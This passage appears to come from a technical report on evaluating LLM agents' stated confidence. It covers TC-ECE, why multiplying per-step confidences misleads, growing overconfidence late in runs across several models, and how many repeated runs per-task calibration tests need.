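The ranking reward depends only on the order of the confidences, and the decision reward favors committing when success is more likely than not. The six intervals overlap, so the results give no reason to prefer one form for ranking. The forms may still differ in calibration, because AUROC could miss the exaggeration that the absolute difference encourages.

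These recordings contain only one run per task, so they cannot show whether confidence distinguishes successful from failed runs of the same task. In the same kind of training on ALFWorld and TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, pooled AUROC rose to 0.681 and 0.722. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787 and 0.855. The trained agent's confidence did contain other information, since its AUROC was still 0.626 and 0.677 after Hathidara removed whatever those two features could predict, compared with 0.534 and 0.479 for the untrained agent.

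TextWorld was the only environment where within-task discrimination seemed to improve when the agent trained on live runs. On tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over whole runs. This is weak evidence that the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Over all mixed-outcome tasks, its early within-task AUROC after training was 0.506, essentially chance, and the control trained only on format scored 0.517. Training also made the agent state a readable confidence more often, and Hathidara could not separate that effect from that of the calibration reward.

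### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

An evaluator might ask how likely each step is to succeed and multiply the answers, instead of asking at each step for confidence in the final outcome. Lin and colleagues use a two-step example to show that the product can be wrong even if the agent is perfectly calibrated on each step. Suppose both steps succeed only when the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is correct for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the agent completes both steps half the time. If step 2 instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the agent never completes the task.

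For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each number after the first is the probability that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. In the example where both steps need heads, that probability is 1 for step 2, and 0.5 × 1 gives the correct answer. Multiplying also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent that notices a failed command and tries again can still succeed.

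Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen an expert planning program's remaining route to the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all 20 would be correct, but all 20 were correct 62% of the time. Agents that had made no mistakes so far were more likely than average to get the next step right.

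That effect makes the product too low, but agents' overconfidence can easily make it too high. Suppose an agent states 0.9 confidence on each of four independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time. It is off by 0.2 on each step, but the product of its confidences is 0.66, while the true chance that all four succeed is 0.24. Lin and colleagues ran a second experiment with chains of four questions and found an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one version of the experiment where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

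### Overconfidence late in a run

For confidence in the final outcome, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It is an ordinary binned ECE in which each checkpoint counts as a separate entry, pairing the agent's confidence at that point with the outcome of the whole run:

TC-ECE = Σ (m_b / M) × |conf_b − succ_b|

where M is the number of checkpoints in all runs, m_b is the number in bin b, and conf_b and succ_b are the mean confidence and success rate in that bin. Long runs contribute more checkpoints and so count for more, unless the evaluator gives each run equal weight.

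TC-ECE pools different stages of the run, so it has the same weakness as ECE for agent F. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each and state its confidence at every step. The TC-ECE was 0.125, but pooling partly hid a change in the signed gap (mean confidence minus success rate), which rose from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth.

The gaps and success rates imply that the agent's average confidence was about 0.49 at the first step and 0.45 at the sixth. Of all 300 runs, 65.7% succeeded, but only 2 of the 15 that reached the sixth step did. The agent was therefore barely less confident when it was still working on a question after most runs had finished, even though it rarely succeeded in those cases.

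Other models also became more overconfident late in their runs, though they started from different levels:

| Model | Tasks | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The ALFWorld runs could last 50 steps, and their gaps cover the first ten and last ten steps. Gemini's figure for the last ten comes from only 13 checkpoints. Three of the four models are small or medium-sized open models, so the results are weaker evidence about the best current agents.

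Correcting the confidence with a single curve for all steps made the problem harder to see. For Qwen2.5-32B, it cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at each step, with the number of runs that reached it. The worst ECE of any step is less reliable, because chance inflates the ECE of small groups. For Qwen2.5-32B, the worst step's ECE was 2.3 times the pooled figure, but simulations of a perfectly calibrated agent typically gave a ratio of 2.2.

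They also compared stated confidence with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, the formula had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 for Llama's, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the models' stated confidence. Llama's score of 0.293 is below chance (0.5), so it tended to be more confident in runs that would fail. Recalibration brought Llama's TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by making its confidence almost constant, with an AUROC of 0.498.

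The models' confidence in single actions could also be misleading. It was too low on average at every stage of the ALFWorld runs, but at the step where a run first went wrong, it averaged 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama. At most one in ten of those runs went on to succeed.

### Can anyone test calibration on a single task?

One objection to per-task measures is that no finite test can establish that an agent's confidence is right for every individual task. Suppose agent G attempts each of its 50 easy tasks once, states 0.9 confidence each time, and succeeds on 45. We would expect this result if every task had a 90% chance of success, but also if 45 tasks were certain to succeed and five were certain to fail, in which case 0.9 is wrong for all 50.

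Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a general result of this kind for predictions of numerical quantities. It applies when no case occurs twice and the forecaster always gives the same answer for the same case. If such a forecaster sometimes passes a test, it would pass at least as often in some other world where it is badly miscalibrated on practically every case. Forecasters that add randomness to their answers can avoid this result, but they gain only a weaker property, which a forecaster can have without being informative.

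The proof assumes that no case repeats, as in medicine, where a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. An evaluator can usually reset the software and run the agent again, and so estimate its probability of success on any task in the test set. A precise estimate takes many runs. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error after 30 runs is still 0.09.

Evaluators can still use repeated runs to bound the share of new tasks that the agent misjudges badly. If the average per-task squared error is ε, the agent's confidence is off by more than δ on at most ε/δ² of tasks. With an average of 0.01, it is off by more than 0.3 on at most about 11% of tasks. The bound applies to new tasks from the same population, apart from sampling error in the average, but it does not identify which tasks the agent misjudges. Evaluators can narrow that down by testing calibration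 within groups chosen in advance, which does not require repeated runs.

To test whether an agent's confidence about a finished attempt distinguishes successes from failures at the same task, the evaluator needs tasks with both outcomes. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 18% in two runs and 41% in five. If it succeeds on 99%, the chance is only 5% even in five runs. The test therefore takes more runs when the agent is more reliable.
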